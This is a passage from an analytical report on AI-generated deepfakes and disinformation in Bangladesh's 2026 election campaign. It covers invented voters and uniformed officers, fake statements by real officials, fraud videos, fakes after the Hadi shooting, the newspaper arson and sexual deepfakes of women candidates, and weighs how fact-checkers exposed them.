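The methods are most convincing in combination because they fail for different reasons. A bad phone camera can make skin look odd but can't add a Google watermark, and light editing of a real recording could leave a watermark but wouldn't make an autorickshaw melt. In the fruit seller's video, the impossible vehicle, nonsense sign and watermark together leave no reasonable doubt that it was AI-generated. Less detail was published about the video of the woman with one arm. Jago News mentions glitching lips and inconsistent shadows, and Prothom Alo did not explain its method. The verdict on that video depends more on several checkers agreeing, and they were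 not entirely independent, since Prothom Alo had read Dismislab's report on the page.

The operators of Uttarbanga Television were less helpful than the maker of another AI video, which showed a supposed Bangladeshi Hindu. The news agency AFP ran still frames from that video through a reverse image search and found a Facebook page with similar clips. The page's owner told AFP on 5 January that they were made with AI, according to Clarion India's *Video of Bangladeshi Hindu Appealing for India’s Help is AI-generated*.

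### The operators' reply

When The Daily Star contacted the page, the operators denied any political ties and said their videos aimed to present the "truth" to society. They avoided direct questions about whether the content was authentic or misleading. Haque Television gave much the same answers.

The denial of political ties may be narrowly accurate. Bubun and Ayon classified the page as Jamaat-aligned based on its posts and did not say that the party ran it. The makers of "Jamaat Shibir Supporters" had likewise told Dismislab in June that supporters were acting on their own. But the page is not politically neutral, whoever owns it, because it repeatedly posts appeals to vote for the scales.

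The page probably also favoured Jamaat before it began posting invented voters. According to Dawn, The Daily Star judged each page's alignment by its 30 most recent posts before data collection began. Collection started on 14 December, and the page's first AI political video appeared the next day. If the reporters kept to that schedule, they must have seen support for Jamaat in older, ordinary posts, and the operators would have adopted AI to promote a party they already favoured.

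They also said that every reaction, comment and share came from a real person. Bubun and Ayon write that this contradicts their findings, and they thought that many of the approving comments under one AI clip in their sample came from bots. But they don't explain how they recognised the bots, and short pious comments are easy to mistake for automated ones.

The Star's *Fake ‘haha’ reactions attack political opponents ahead of Bangladesh elections* (2026), a Malaysian reprint of a Daily Star investigation, describes a network of Facebook pages that openly sold reach, reactions and followers. The reporters posed as clients of four sellers and ordered reactions for memes on five dummy pages. Uttarbanga Television's operators could easily have bought engagement too, but the investigation does not show that they did. If they did, the 55,000 reactions to the video of the woman with one arm overstate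 real people's interest. Early bought reactions could also have led Facebook's ranking software to show the video to more users.

### Conviction and income

The best evidence about why people run such pages is an interview in Islam and Abrar's investigation. An administrator of a page that makes AI campaign videos told Dismislab that they wanted to see an Islamic party in power. The administrator claimed no direct financial motive but acknowledged that the pages generated income. Dismislab did not identify the page, so the administrator may not be connected to Uttarbanga Television.

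The administrator's statement about motive deserves some caution, because people who produce propaganda have a reason to say they are acting from belief rather than for money. The admission about income is more credible because it weakens the administrator's own story. The same person managed two other pages in the sample, and so was involved in three of the 21 pages investigated. A list of pages can therefore make a campaign seem to involve more people than it does.

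Facebook can pay the owners of popular pages. On 31 August 2025 its parent company, Meta, replaced several older schemes, including payments for advertisements in videos and performance bonuses, with a single content monetisation programme. It covers photographs and text posts as well as videos, and page owners need an invitation to join. bdnews24.com's *Dismislab finds government agencies earning on Facebook despite Meta’s monetisation policy* (2026) gives these details and reports that at least 19 pages of Bangladeshi law-enforcement agencies had access. Meta's policy excludes government institutions. If the company overlooked the verified page of the Bangladesh Police, it could easily have overlooked a political page called Uttarbanga Television.

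Dismislab found the police pages through Meta's list of partner publishers and an archive kept by WHAT TO FIX, a research group based in the Netherlands. The same records might show whether Uttarbanga Television had access to the programme. Without that check, any estimate of its income from eight million views would be a guess.

Similar pages in other countries have earned money in several ways. In the Philippines, PressOne.PH reported that political pages such as Duterte News Info and Bagong Pilipinas were in Facebook's payment scheme. Another page, Kwentong Bubwit, used AI to depict politicians as babies. It sold pillows of the baby politicians and made advertisements for a local brand of nappies.

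A page's contents can also be a poor guide to its owner's beliefs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who earns advertising revenue from Facebook pages with racist videos for British audiences. He doesn't share the hostility to Muslims that his videos stir up, and with AI tools he doesn't need to understand their message to make them.

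Uttarbanga Television looks different because its videos consistently favoured one side and its support for Jamaat probably came before the AI clips. An operator who cared only about money could have made clips of invented voters for BNP supporters as well. But followers who came for pro-Jamaat clips would want more of them, so supporting only one party may also have been profitable. The motive was most likely a mixture of belief and income, as the anonymous administrator described, in unknown proportions.

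The mix of financial and political motives would matter to anyone trying to stop such pages. If Meta cut off the payments, an operator who wanted money would probably move to another subject, but a committed supporter could carry on at very little cost.

### Whether Facebook removed the page

The page was still online well into January. Prothom Alo could still see the view count of the one-armed woman's video eight days after its upload, and The Daily Star published the operators' reply on 25 January. On 11 February, the day before the vote, Dawn's reprint cited the elephant handler's video and mentioned no action against the page.

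It is unclear whether Meta later removed the page. According to the broadcaster Ekushey TV, in early December 2026, almost ten months after the election, the government asked Meta to restrict access from Bangladesh to several pages that the government accused of spreading extremism and rumours. The Awami League's page became unavailable in the country as a result, but it is uncertain whether the request also covered Uttarbanga Television.

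## Invented army and police officers

Some AI videos show invented characters in uniform. In one, a man dressed as a Bangladesh Army officer urges viewers to support a particular party. By 18 January 2026 it had more than one million views, about as many as Uttarbanga Television's video of the woman with one arm. Prothom Alo recorded over 89,000 reactions to it, about 60 per cent more than to the video of the woman, along with about 2,500 comments and 26,000 shares. Two videos are too few to show that a uniform attracts more engagement.

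Prothom Alo reported that fact-checking had confirmed the video was AI-generated, but it did not say how or name the party. The party may have been Jamaat, because Bubun and Ayon describe a reel in which an AI-generated army officer says there is no alternative to Jamaat for ending terror and extortion. They give no view count, so it is unclear whether the two reports concern the same video.

On 14 January, the army warned on its official Facebook page that "vested quarters" were spreading AI-generated content and misleading photocards to damage its image, and it asked the public not to be misled. The video was still online four days later. Prothom Alo does not mention any request from the army to remove it or say that the warning singled it out, so its staying online doesn't show that a platform refused to take it down.

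### What the uniform implies

An invented officer in uniform who endorses a party suggests that the army, or part of it, has taken a side, whereas an invented fruit seller who supports Jamaat suggests only how one man will vote and how people like him might.

The suggestion was serious because soldiers were about to guard the vote. Brigadier General Dewan Mohammad Monzur Hossain, the army's director of military operations, described the plan at a press conference on 5 February (bdnews24.com, *Army raises alarm over social media misinformation as ‘key threat’ before polls*, 2026). The army had deployed 100,000 soldiers, up from at most 42,000 in previous elections. For the first time, they could go as far as the premises of polling centres instead of waiting at a distance as a reserve force. When the video of the man in uniform passed a million views, 35,000 soldiers were already in the field.

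Nobody has measured how the video affected the people who believed it. It might have made supporters of the endorsed party feel safer about going to vote. Opponents might have expected hostile soldiers at the polling centre and stayed at home, or later refused to accept the result.

At a press conference, Monzur Hossain called false and misleading content on social media the "biggest threat" to the election. He said its aims included discouraging people from voting and casting doubt on the neutrality of the institutions involved. A video of a partisan officer could do both. But the army also had reason to stress an outside threat. A reporter at the press conference asked him why killings had continued despite the army's presence.

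An invented officer is easier to refute than an invented voter in one respect, because the army can say that it endorses nobody. But the army can't bring forward the man in the video, and a suspicious viewer may decide that he said publicly what his superiors would not admit.

### Police officers who predict a Jamaat victory

In a 16-second video from December 2025, a police officer at a press conference announces the results of a survey. The BNP will win 40 seats, Jamaat 190 and the NCP 20, he says, and he calls it "our survey". He promises the rule of the Qur'an by February and asks viewers to praise God and share the video. (Jamaat won 68 seats.)

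The video appeared on 7 December in a Facebook group called "Barrister Arman Supporters' Group", and Dismislab published its fact-check in Bangla the next day. By then the video had 783 views on Facebook, and a copy on YouTube had 19,000. Tabassum, in *Viral police officer's statement about election survey is AI-generated*, found that the Bangla letters on the officer's nameplate formed no words. The sign behind him read "BANNNICH POLICE" until the eight-second mark, when a new Veo 3 segment would begin. The wording and the logo then changed, and a second nameplate appeared. Hive Moderation, an AI detector, gave a 98 per cent likelihood that the video was AI-generated.

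Tabassum also looked for any sign of such a police survey and found none. This check would have worked even if a better generator had spelled "Bangladesh" correctly, because there would still be no record of a survey that the police never held.

Bubun and Ayon describe a similar 30-second reel that soon followed, on 11 January, with a higher seat prediction. In it, another invented police officer at a staged press conference predicts 200 seats for Jamaat and uses abusive language to accuse the BNP of systematic extortion.

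A Facebook page called Akhi's Story specialised in such characters. Bubun and Ayon counted six of its AI videos with police officers, who either condemned the BNP's alleged crimes or celebrated Jamaat's coming victory. Two videos equated support for Jamaat and its student wing, Shibir, with support for Islam. One asked viewers to vote "in favour of Islam", and the other treated Shibir's wins in student council elections as victories for the religion.

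They do not report how far the six videos spread, but their totals set an upper limit. Akhi's Story and two other pro-Jamaat pages, Haque Television and Jamaat Shibir Supporters, together drew about 14 per cent of all engagement in the sample, or roughly 230,000 reactions, comments and shares on 29 posts in the first 24 hours after each post. The police videos account for an unknown part of this. The video of the man in army uniform had drawn about 117,000 by 18 January, although it may have been online for much longer than 24 hours.

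Islam and Abrar found more police characters in the first half of January. A woman in khaki uniform says that Jamaat is immensely popular and that foreign superpowers want it in power. Another officer says only that he personally believes the country would be better off under Jamaat, but his uniform gives that opinion official weight.

Islam and Abrar considered false endorsements from official figures a prominent feature of the pro-Jamaat videos. On the BNP side, they found AI-generated children, some wearing clothes made of paddy sheaves, and Bubun and Ayon found invented Islamic preachers. Neither investigation describes an officer endorsing the BNP. Each side may have been compensating for a weakness. Jamaat had never led a government, so approval from officers could make a Jamaat government seem more normal, while preachers could help the BNP against a rival that claimed to speak for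 Islam. The makers might also just have repeated what had worked for similar pages.

### False statements by real officers

The Awami League had called a "lockdown" protest for 13 November 2025, and in the days before it people burned buses and planted crude bombs in Dhaka. On 12 November a Facebook page named "Amora Harbona" posted a fake 16-second video of Sheikh Mohammad Sajjat Ali, the commissioner of the Dhaka Metropolitan Police. In it, he appears to say that his officers caught a BNP member setting fire to a bus in order to blame the Awami League. He then appears to ask bus and truck owners to keep their vehicles off the streets on the 13th.

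The video is a deepfake. Islam, in *AI-generated video circulates claiming DMP commissioner confirmed arrest of BNP activist*, traced the scene to a report that the broadcaster Channel 24 had put on YouTube a day earlier. In the original, the commissioner discusses security for the lockdown. His voice is different, and nothing he says matches the fake. The fake has a "Veo" watermark in one corner and an imitation of the Channel 24 logo without the number. The page's post had more than 500 shares when Islam checked it, and several other pages had posted copies. Another fact-checking organisation, Rumor Scanner, concluded that the video was AI-generated, according to BSS's *AI-generated video circulating propaganda against BNP* (2025).

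Early on 13 November, the police warned the public about a distorted clip of the commissioner with an artificial voice, blamed "defeated quarters" and threatened legal action, as Dhaka Tribune's *DMP warns against distorted video of commissioner circulated on social media* reports. The quick warning mattered because people need to believe a false request to keep buses off the road for only one day for it to work. It is not known whether any bus owner obeyed the request.

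Sajjat Ali was one of several targets. Police Headquarters warned the same day that people were adding artificial voices to photographs of senior officers, including the police superintendent of Tangail district and the headquarters' media chief, according to BSS's *PHQ warns public against fake social media videos* (2025). BanglaFact examined a deepfake of the media chief, H M Shahadat Hossain, in which he says that traffic has been at a standstill since the morning and that citizens support the lockdown. BSS's *BanglaFact identifies fake video using name of Police Headquarters* (2025) says the video came from "an Awami propaganda page".

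Fakes about the security forces were already common that summer. About 31 per cent of the 71 items in BanglaFact's study of July to September concerned the army or the police, and most of these were negative. In one, the national police chief, Baharul Alam, appears to declare 5 August, the anniversary of Hasina's fall, "Police Martyrdom Day". Another purports to show a crowd chanting slogans against the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman. These fakes embarrassed the forces or portrayed them as opposed to the uprising, whereas the pro-Jamaat videos of the winter relied on the forces' prestige.

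A faked statement by a real, named officer can do more immediate harm than an invented officer's endorsement. A bus owner has reason to act on a request from Dhaka's police commissioner, but an unknown officer who praises Jamaat gives him nothing to do until polling day. Fakes of a real officer are also easier to disprove, because fact-checkers can compare the voice with his and look for the original recording, which they can't do for an invented officer.

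Finding the original also exposes fakes that involve no AI. In November, at least three videos circulated with the claim that the army had said it would play no effective role during the lockdown. *Old videos circulate claiming army will not play effective role during lockdown* (Tabassum and Arpa, 2025) traced one to a speech the army chief gave to journalists in August 2024. The footage was genuine but predated the protest by 15 months.

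A police denial is not enough to establish that an image or video is fake. In August 2025 a photograph circulated showing Masud Alam, a deputy commissioner of the Dhaka police, grabbing a student's face during a clash with protesters. The police declared it AI-generated, but Islam showed that it was real. Several photographers had captured the scene from different angles, two of them confirmed it, and the files' metadata supported their account. Less than three months later, the same police force said the commissioner's video was AI-generated. That claim was correct, but the good evidence for it is the Channel 24 recording.

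### The Rapid Action Battalion officer and the planted bombs

A video from early November shows an invented officer of the Rapid Action Battalion (RAB), an elite police unit, talking about the crude bombs found in Dhaka schools. He says RAB has evidence that the BNP and Shibir planted them to frame the Awami League. The logo of a popular news outlet appears in the corner. Like the commissioner's deepfake, the video clears the Awami League of violence before its own protest and blames the BNP.

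The Business Standard's *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?* treats the officer as fictitious and the video as an attempt to help the lockdown succeed. The newspaper gives no view count and does not say who checked the video or how. It reports that the movements looked natural and that the only visible flaw was a brief fade-out in the middle. A fade could hide the join between two generated segments, but it is weak evidence on its own. The newspaper may well be right, but the published evidence is much weaker than for the commissioner's video.

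If the officer is invented, only RAB can authoritatively refute him, and it would have to deny having evidence that nobody outside the unit could see. Viewers who distrust RAB might take the denial as confirmation that the evidence exists.

### The army's warning of December 2026

The army warned the public about AI-generated falsehoods again on 1 December 2026, almost ten months after the election. Its public relations wing said that people had recently been using AI to make and spread false content "against the Bangladesh Army", and that it was working to identify those responsible. The statement, as reported in bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026), does not identify any video, page or party, so it is unclear what prompted the warning. In October the same office had asked the public not to spread misleading information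 about the army chief, according to bdnews24.com. The two statements may concern the same campaign, but nothing in the December warning connects them.

The army asked people to check material before sharing it, to look for inconsistencies in picture and sound, and to use fact-checking services and AI-detection tools if necessary. Looking for inconsistencies would have exposed the officer from "BANNNICH POLICE" but probably not the RAB officer. The army also recommended its official Facebook page for reliable information. That advice is more useful for a video like the one of the man in uniform, because a viewer who can't tell whether he is real can still check whether the army has endorsed a party.

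## Fakes of real politicians and the images after the Hadi shooting

On polling day in January 2024, a deepfake showed Abdullah Nahid Nigar, a candidate in Gaibandha-1, announcing her withdrawal. It was made with AI from a picture on her Facebook profile. In the caption, she steps aside out of respect for the prime minister's decision and asks voters to support Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. The announcement was believable because the ruling Awami League had already withdrawn its own nominee there under an agreement with the Jatiya Party.

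The video was poorly made. Raso noticed that the lips did not match the words and that the voice did not sound like Nigar's. A fake page in her name, with only four likes, posted the video. A page called Gaibandha Gazette also posted it, and some commenters there welcomed the "good news". Nigar denied the story on her two real pages, and photographs of her touring polling centres showed that she was still a candidate. She went on to win the seat.

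The timing made the video dangerous despite its faults. A supporter who saw it on the way to the polling centre might have voted for someone else or gone home, and a correction that evening would have come too late.

Reviews of the 2026 campaign describe no similar video. *Fake alliances, seat-sharing, and surveys shape election disinformation narratives* (Raso, 2026) covers 89 false election claims that fact-checkers examined between 16 December and 15 January. The closest parallel is a claim that the Election Commission had cancelled the nominations of BNP leader Tarique Rahman and Jamaat leader Shafiqur Rahman. In other fabricated statements, Tarique Rahman refuses to take part without the Awami League, and an election commissioner suspends the vote. All circulated at least four weeks before polling day, which left time to correct them.

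However, Raso's review ended too early to catch a repeat of the 2024 trick. The EU Election Observation Mission counted about 70 fact-checks and analyses that three organisations published on election day alone, but did not list them. They could include one about a false withdrawal in a single constituency, or such a fake could have gone unnoticed.

### Free money from the Rahman family

Many of the 2026 deepfakes showed members of Tarique Rahman's family offering viewers money. In a widely shared clip that Rabbi mentions, Rahman's daughter Zaima promises 20,000 taka (about 140 euros) through bKash, a mobile payment service, to people who leave their phone numbers in the comments, and many people left theirs.

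*Financial Fraud or Political Strategy?*, by Munmun, describes several such videos. In one, Tarique Rahman promises 20,000 taka to everyone in the country to mark the election, and an AI-generated crowd cheers. In another, his wife, Zubaida, offers financial help in exchange for votes for the BNP. A third shows the couple and their daughter, Zaima, holding stacks of cash under a caption offering 60,000 taka. The occasion might be Zaima's birthday, a religious festival or Ramadan, but the instructions hardly change: follow the page, share the video (often in ten groups) and post a mobile payment number.

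The fraud happened by telephone. The Dissent contacted people who had left their numbers under a video of Zubaida Rahman. Callers had asked some of them to send money first so that the donation could be released, and some had paid and received nothing. Two people Dismislab contacted had left numbers but heard from no one. Still, the fraudsters could get the phone numbers of people who probably believed the offer from the comments. Telling viewers to share the video also brought in more potential victims at no cost.

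Munmun found at least 13 pages running these offers, all created between 6 January and 7 February. One with 5,500 followers was named "Zaima Rahman 1M", implying that it had a million, and another had a blue verification tick pasted beside its profile picture. Several of the pages ran Facebook groups together and may have had the same operators.

Sumon Rahman, who heads the media studies department at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, told Dismislab that the motive was financial, not political. The history of the page "Yamin Bhai" supports him. Until late January, it posted a vlogger's videos of other people with similar false promises of money, and it began using the Rahmans only later. Fraudsters kept using Tarique Rahman's face after he became prime minister. Rumor Scanner's *Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Tarique Rahman Announced BB-Approved 18,300 Taka Investment Scheme* examines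 a clip made by adding new audio to an old video of him to sell an investment.

The video of Zubaida Rahman was a fraud, but it could still have affected the election. A viewer who believed it would conclude that the BNP was buying votes, and someone who lost money might blame the party. Another viewer might vote for the BNP in the hope of being paid. No one has tried to find out which reaction was more common.

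### Ridicule and false accusation

The fake video of the NCP leaders Hasnat Abdullah and Sarjis Alam dancing shirtless differs in that it doesn't urge viewers to do anything and can affect them even if they don't believe it. A fact-check may therefore do little to reduce its effect. The experiment by Hameleers and colleagues found that a deepfake can lower people's opinion of a politician even when they doubt it, but the politicians in those deepfakes voiced extreme views. Some voters might find two young men dancing in lungis undignified, while others might find them likeable.

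Abdul Alim, the election expert, was more worried about the supporters of a humiliated candidate. He told Prothom Alo that they "will not tolerate it" and that this could lead to violence. The newspaper reported no violence over the dancing video and did not say how many times it had been viewed.

False accusations of crime were more serious. The EU observers found several viral, manipulated videos alleging that BNP candidates had assaulted women. At least 1,000 posts repeated the claim and called the party "women abusers". Towards the end of the campaign, accounts supporting Jamaat used the same theme to present Jamaat as the protector of women. The observers do not say how many of these videos involved AI. Unlike the dance, an allegation of assault does harm mainly if people believe it, so a prompt correction could help.

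### Endorsements from Mahathir Mohamad and Khaleda Zia

Global Voices describes a deepfake in which the former Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad endorses Sheikh Hasina as the legitimate leader of Bangladesh, which he never did. Mahathir was presumably chosen because many Bangladeshis would recognise him but few would know what he had recently said. Other deepfakes showed Hasina making statements from exile in India, or suggested that she still held power. These videos could encourage the belief that an election without her party, the Awami League, did not count, though they could not win it seats because it was not on the ballot.

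A fake speech by Khaleda Zia, Tarique Rahman's mother, was subtler. She was a former prime minister and the BNP's chairperson. A YouTube channel posted the video on 7 December, while she was seriously ill in hospital. It drew more than 300,000 views, according to Afreen, who checked it for Dismislab. In the video, Khaleda Zia says she may not return and asks people to vote wisely if she is gone. She tells them not to vote for any extortionist, "whoever they may be".

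She names no party in the speech, but extortion was the main accusation Jamaat's supporters made against the BNP. A BNP voter who believed the speech was real would have heard the party's leader repeat its opponents' attack in what sounded like a farewell. She was ill and died within weeks. Her illness made it plausible that she would speak this way and harder for her to deny the speech in person.

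Some fakes were flattering. AI-generated pictures showed Tarique Rahman digging a field with a spade and shaking hands with children at events he never attended. Another image, supposedly of his family at dinner, had nearly 85,000 reactions by the evening of 3 January, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Viral AI Image Falsely Claims Tarique Rahman's Family Dinner*. One person at the table wears an office identity card and others wear formal shawls. Prothom Alo found that two news outlets had published AI images of his return to Bangladesh as genuine. Editors may check a picture less carefully when it shows a real event and contains no accusation.

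### Invented quotations on photocards

False quotation was the most common technique in Raso's review, with at least 43 of the 89 claims attributing invented quotes to politicians or government advisers. Many appeared on photocards, and Global Voices counts 20 such fake quotations edited with AI among its 72 cases. They included statements attributed to Jamaat's Syed Abdullah Muhammad Taher on cards carrying the logos of Somoy TV and Channel i, and inflammatory remarks attributed to the NCP leader Nahid Islam.

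The fabrications usually confirmed what opponents already suspected. Jamaat had opposed independence from Pakistan, and in fake statements its secretary general promised Pakistani laws and its leader promised to end Victory Day, which celebrates victory in the 1971 war. The NCP was divided over its pact with Jamaat. One false claim was that Hasnat Abdullah had threatened to resign if the alliance went ahead, and another was that a colleague had refused "the stigma of collaborators". Some NCP members really did resign, so these two claims were hard to dismiss as implausible.

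Global Voices argues that readers found the quotations more credible when they saw similar ones under several trusted logos. This is plausible, since readers normally treat a second news report as confirmation, but Global Voices presents no test of it.

AI makes little difference to faking a photocard, since ordinary image software can already change the words. The best check is simply to look for the card on the outlet's own page. If the outlet did not publish it, the quotation has no source, whether or not a detector finds traces of AI.

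### The shooting of Osman Hadi

The killing of Sharif Osman Hadi prompted fakes that used most of these techniques within a few days. Hadi, 32, was the spokesperson of Inqilab Moncho, a group that came out of the 2024 uprising, and he planned to stand as an independent in Dhaka-8. On 12 December 2025, the day after the election date was announced, two men on a motorcycle shot him in the head in central Dhaka. Global Voices dates the shooting to 11 December, but the EU observers, FactWatch and International IDEA's *Bangladesh* (2025) give the 12th. FactWatch also says it was a Friday, which fits only the later date.

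The first fakes appeared to show who had carried out the attack, which was what people most wanted to know. On the day of the attack, The Dissent analysed a picture of a masked suspect. An image of an unmasked man, supposedly from security cameras, circulated soon afterwards, but FactWatch found that it was AI-generated. A six-second video then appeared to show the gunman's arrest on a train to Sylhet. DigiBangla Tech's *Fake Feeds Flood Social Media After Sharif Osman Hadi Shooting, Says FactWatch* (2025) reports that the hand restraining the suspect belongs to no visible person, a sign that the video was fake.

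An AI-generated image of Shadik Kayem drinking tea with the suspect, Faisal Karim Masud, began circulating on 14 December. Kayem was vice-president of the Dhaka University student union, whose election Shibir candidates had won.

The tea picture circulated alongside forged photocards that also implicated Shibir. A fake BBC Bangla card claimed that Shibir had attacked Hadi so that Kayem could have his constituency. A card in the name of the newspaper Amar Desh said that the attacker's phone records included Kayem's number. Another, with the logo of the broadcaster RTV, claimed that Dhaka's police commissioner had linked the attackers to Jamaat and Shibir. All of these claims were invented, as was the meeting shown in the tea picture. It is not known whether the same people made them.

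The RTV card, a much simpler forgery than the tea picture, had the clearest political effect. It kept the photograph from a genuine card that RTV had published on 13 December but changed the headline, which had said only that the police had identified the gunmen. The Dhaka police labelled the altered version fake the same day, but Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, one of the BNP's most senior officials, had already repeated the accusation at a public event. He later expressed regret for what he called an "unintentional mistake".

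While Hadi was in hospital, other AI-generated pictures showed him opening his eyes. After he died in Singapore on 18 December, someone took a genuine photograph of his grave and used AI to add a dog sitting on it. An image of his funeral was also AI-generated. DigiBangla Tech's *Fake Photos, Fabricated Footage Flood Social Media* (2025) says fact-checkers compared it with the live broadcast, in which the scene never occurs. That comparison is more persuasive than the detector scores of over 99 per cent that the fact-checkers also cite.

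After Hadi's death, some of the false accusations targeted India, which he had often criticised. Chowdhury (2025), in *Al Jazeera Report Claiming Indian Role In Usman Hadi's Death*, found that one video used a cloned voice over real Al Jazeera footage. Alam (2025), in *Fact Check*, found AI-generated audio in a similar clip of the Indian journalist Palki Sharma. Hillis (2025), in *Killing of Sharif Osman Hadi Followed by a Wave of Online Misinformation*, traced the pictures in a supposed France 24 report accusing Indian intelligence to the channel's coverage of the men's 100 metres final at the Paris Olympics.

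Masud, the real suspect, was a former leader of the Chhatra League, the Awami League's banned student wing. His background supported neither the story about Shibir nor the one about India, and it did not prove the Awami League's involvement either. In December a senior police officer said investigators had no concrete evidence linking any party to the murder. As the vote approached, altered cards in the name of the news site Barta Bazar still accused Jamaat of sponsoring the murder.

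Fakes continued to circulate after the election. In *AI‑generated videos circulate claiming arrest of two Osman Hadi murder suspects*, Munmun debunked several videos of Masud and an associate in Indian custody. Indian police did arrest the two men on 8 March 2026. According to Tabassum, the newspaper Jugantor illustrated its report with an AI-generated picture of them in custody, and other outlets made the same mistake. In *Photo showing Juma with Osman Hadi murder suspect is AI‑generated*, Islam examined another fake picture of Masud, this time with the student leader Fatema Tasnim Juma. The post had only about 400 reactions, but a false link to a murder can endanger the person accused even if few people see it.

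### The burning of Prothom Alo and The Daily Star

On the night of Hadi's death, mobs attacked and burned the offices of Prothom Alo and The Daily Star and set fire to Chhayanaut, a cultural institution. The next evening, a crowd burned the office of Udichi, another cultural institution. The Daily Star and Dismislab later analysed 3,064 Facebook posts from 13 to 19 December. Their findings, republished by Prothom Alo (2026), are the best evidence of what online content had to do with the fires.

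For more than a year before the shooting, two expatriate influencers, Pinaki Bhattacharya in France and Elias Hossain in the United States, had accused the newspapers of serving India. After the shooting, posts claimed that the papers had "set the ground" for it. The first widely shared call for violence in the sample, posted on 15 December in an anti-India Facebook group with 68,000 members, showed the Prothom Alo building marked with a red cross. Another post that day, by the moderator of a group with more than 100,000 members, told people to burn both offices. Most of the posts came from profiles with realistic names but little personal information, according to The Daily Star (2026).

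News of Hadi's death came at about 9.40 pm on 18 December. Between 10 and 11 pm, at least nine posts called directly for violence. A small group gathered outside Prothom Alo at about 11.15. By the time the attack began half an hour later, 34 more calls for violence had appeared. At midnight Hossain told his followers to come to Prothom Alo because "half the job is done". At 12.20 am he sent them on to The Daily Star. Within four minutes its staff tried to leave the building and found a mob throwing stones. They fled to the roof, where 29 people were trapped in smoke until after 4 am.

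The timing closely links the posts to the attacks but does not always show which came first. Hossain's midnight post cannot have started an attack that had begun 15 minutes earlier. His 12.20 post could have directed people to The Daily Star, but a crowd would have had only four minutes to read it and move, and others had been naming the paper as a target for days. A 21-year-old psychology student who posted a threat that night told the reporters that he had seen people on the streets and wanted to "spread the word". The crowd prompted his post, which may then have drawn more people.

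The attacks on cultural institutions are better evidence that the posts helped to choose targets. At 11.38 pm a user published a list of four places, including Chhayanaut, with their addresses, and other users copied it word for word. Chhayanaut was on fire about two hours later. Threats against Udichi had circulated since that night, but attackers did not reach it until about 7 pm on 19 December, so anyone monitoring Facebook would have had most of a day to protect it.

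The study has weaknesses. One of its two authors was a victim of the attack, and the researchers collected posts by searching for the targets' names, so they were bound to find threats against them. They do not report asking members of the mob what they had read. Online hostility alone was not enough to cause arson. In November 2024, crowds chanted outside both newspapers for several days over the same accusations without burning them down. In December 2025, the mob also had Hadi's death to avenge, and the police did little to stop it. An additional police commissioner later said that intervening might have led to live fire, while the Dhaka commissioner blamed traffic.

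Even so, false claims and calls to violence on Facebook very likely helped gather the crowds and influenced which buildings they attacked. The EU observers went further and wrote that such content had "orchestrated" the arson. Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) also refers to a direct link, but it relies on the same investigations, so it adds no independent proof. Official inquiries into Hadi's killing and the fires were still under way when the observers reported in April.

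No published evidence ties an AI-generated image to the arson. The posts that The Daily Star and Dismislab describe are mostly plain text, and the few pictures include the marked photograph of the building and a satirical photocard. Their search would have missed an AI image that did not name any of the targets. But the known AI images don't match the attack's motive or timing well. The tea picture blamed a leader linked to Shibir, while the mob was angry with newspapers it considered pro-Indian. The fake Al Jazeera report did blame India, but it used footage that the broadcaster first published on 19 December, after both newspaper offices had burned.

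While the journalists were on the roof, Hossain falsely told his followers that nobody was trapped in the building. This was more immediately dangerous than the other falsehoods that night, because the mob was blocking the fire engines and people who believed him had less reason to let them through. The lie was ordinary text, and he needed only a large following to spread it. His four posts after 12.20 am drew more than 2.67 million reactions, comments and shares.

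Meta removed Hossain's page on the afternoon of 19 December, more than 12 hours after the attacks. The telecommunications regulator reported 165 items to social media companies during the violence and complained to Meta that evening that the company had not acted on urgent requests. Many of the posts were still online in late January.

### Sexual fakes of women in politics

Activate Rights, a Bangladeshi non-profit, found that people had used generative AI to make explicit images of women candidates during the campaign. It also concluded that women, who made up only 4 per cent of candidates, suffered a disproportionate share of online abuse (IANS, *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes*, 2026). IANS does not say how many images were made. The day before the vote, UN Bangladesh (2026) also drew attention to reports of deepfakes and image-based abuse of women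 in public life.

The practice was well established before the campaign. In an earlier study of fact-checks, Activate Rights identified 17 women whom abusers had persistently targeted in the 14 months after Hasina's fall. Prothom Alo's *Online violence against women increases with their presence in political space* describes methods such as swapping a woman's face onto another person's body, forging photocards and spreading sexual rumours. The abusers often added nationalist or religious language that made a woman appear to have betrayed her country or faith as well as her family's honour.

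Thirteen of the women were attacked for their own prominence. They included three NCP leaders, two student coordinators, a BNP leader and three actresses. The other four were relatives of well-known men: two wives, a daughter and a mother. Activate Rights calls this targeting of relatives "guilt by association". A man who can ignore insults to himself may find it much harder to stay in politics when strangers circulate degrading pictures of his daughter.

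Dilshana Parul, the NCP's candidate in Dhaka-19, is one of the few candidates who have discussed their experiences of abuse under their own names. The Sentinel's *Cyber abuse, threats shadow women candidates in Bangladesh elections* reports that she faced relentless trolling for wearing a headscarf from supporters of rival parties and people who considered themselves progressive. She also said that attackers had threatened her campaign workers. She described trolling and threats, not fabricated images, but Dhaka Tribune's *Female candidates face rising cyber harassment ahead of Bangladesh polls* (2026) lists AI-driven attacks among the abuse that women candidates faced.

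A sexual fake can harm a woman even when everyone knows it is false. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), Sultana, Saha and colleagues interviewed 15 women. One, a 23-year-old student they call Riya, was active in several voluntary organisations until other students circulated explicit images with her face. She was pressured to resign from all of the organisations, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Another participant said that people immediately assume a woman in such a video must be "bad" but would excuse a man. A third could not imagine explaining one to her parents because the subject was taboo.

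Fact-checking is a weak remedy for explicit fake images, because a correction tells more people that they exist, and some people will then look for them. It works better against the claim that Tarique Rahman offered people 20,000 taka, which a fact-checker can largely settle by showing that he never made the offer.

Women in the Activate Rights study said the attacks made them reconsider how visible they wanted to be. One anonymous participant had begun to weigh every public statement and described "constant pressure to withdraw from public engagement". The researchers concluded that seeing prominent women attacked discouraged others from entering politics. Tanvir Mahatab Abir of Rumor Scanner made the same argument to Prothom Alo about fabricated images of women who sought nomination for parliament's reserved seats, which parties fill after the election.

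No one knows how many women stayed out of the race for this reason. The parties themselves kept most women off the ballot. Jamaat and 30 other parties nominated none, and the BNP nominated ten. Fake images may have discouraged some women from seeking a nomination, but those who were willing had little chance of getting one.

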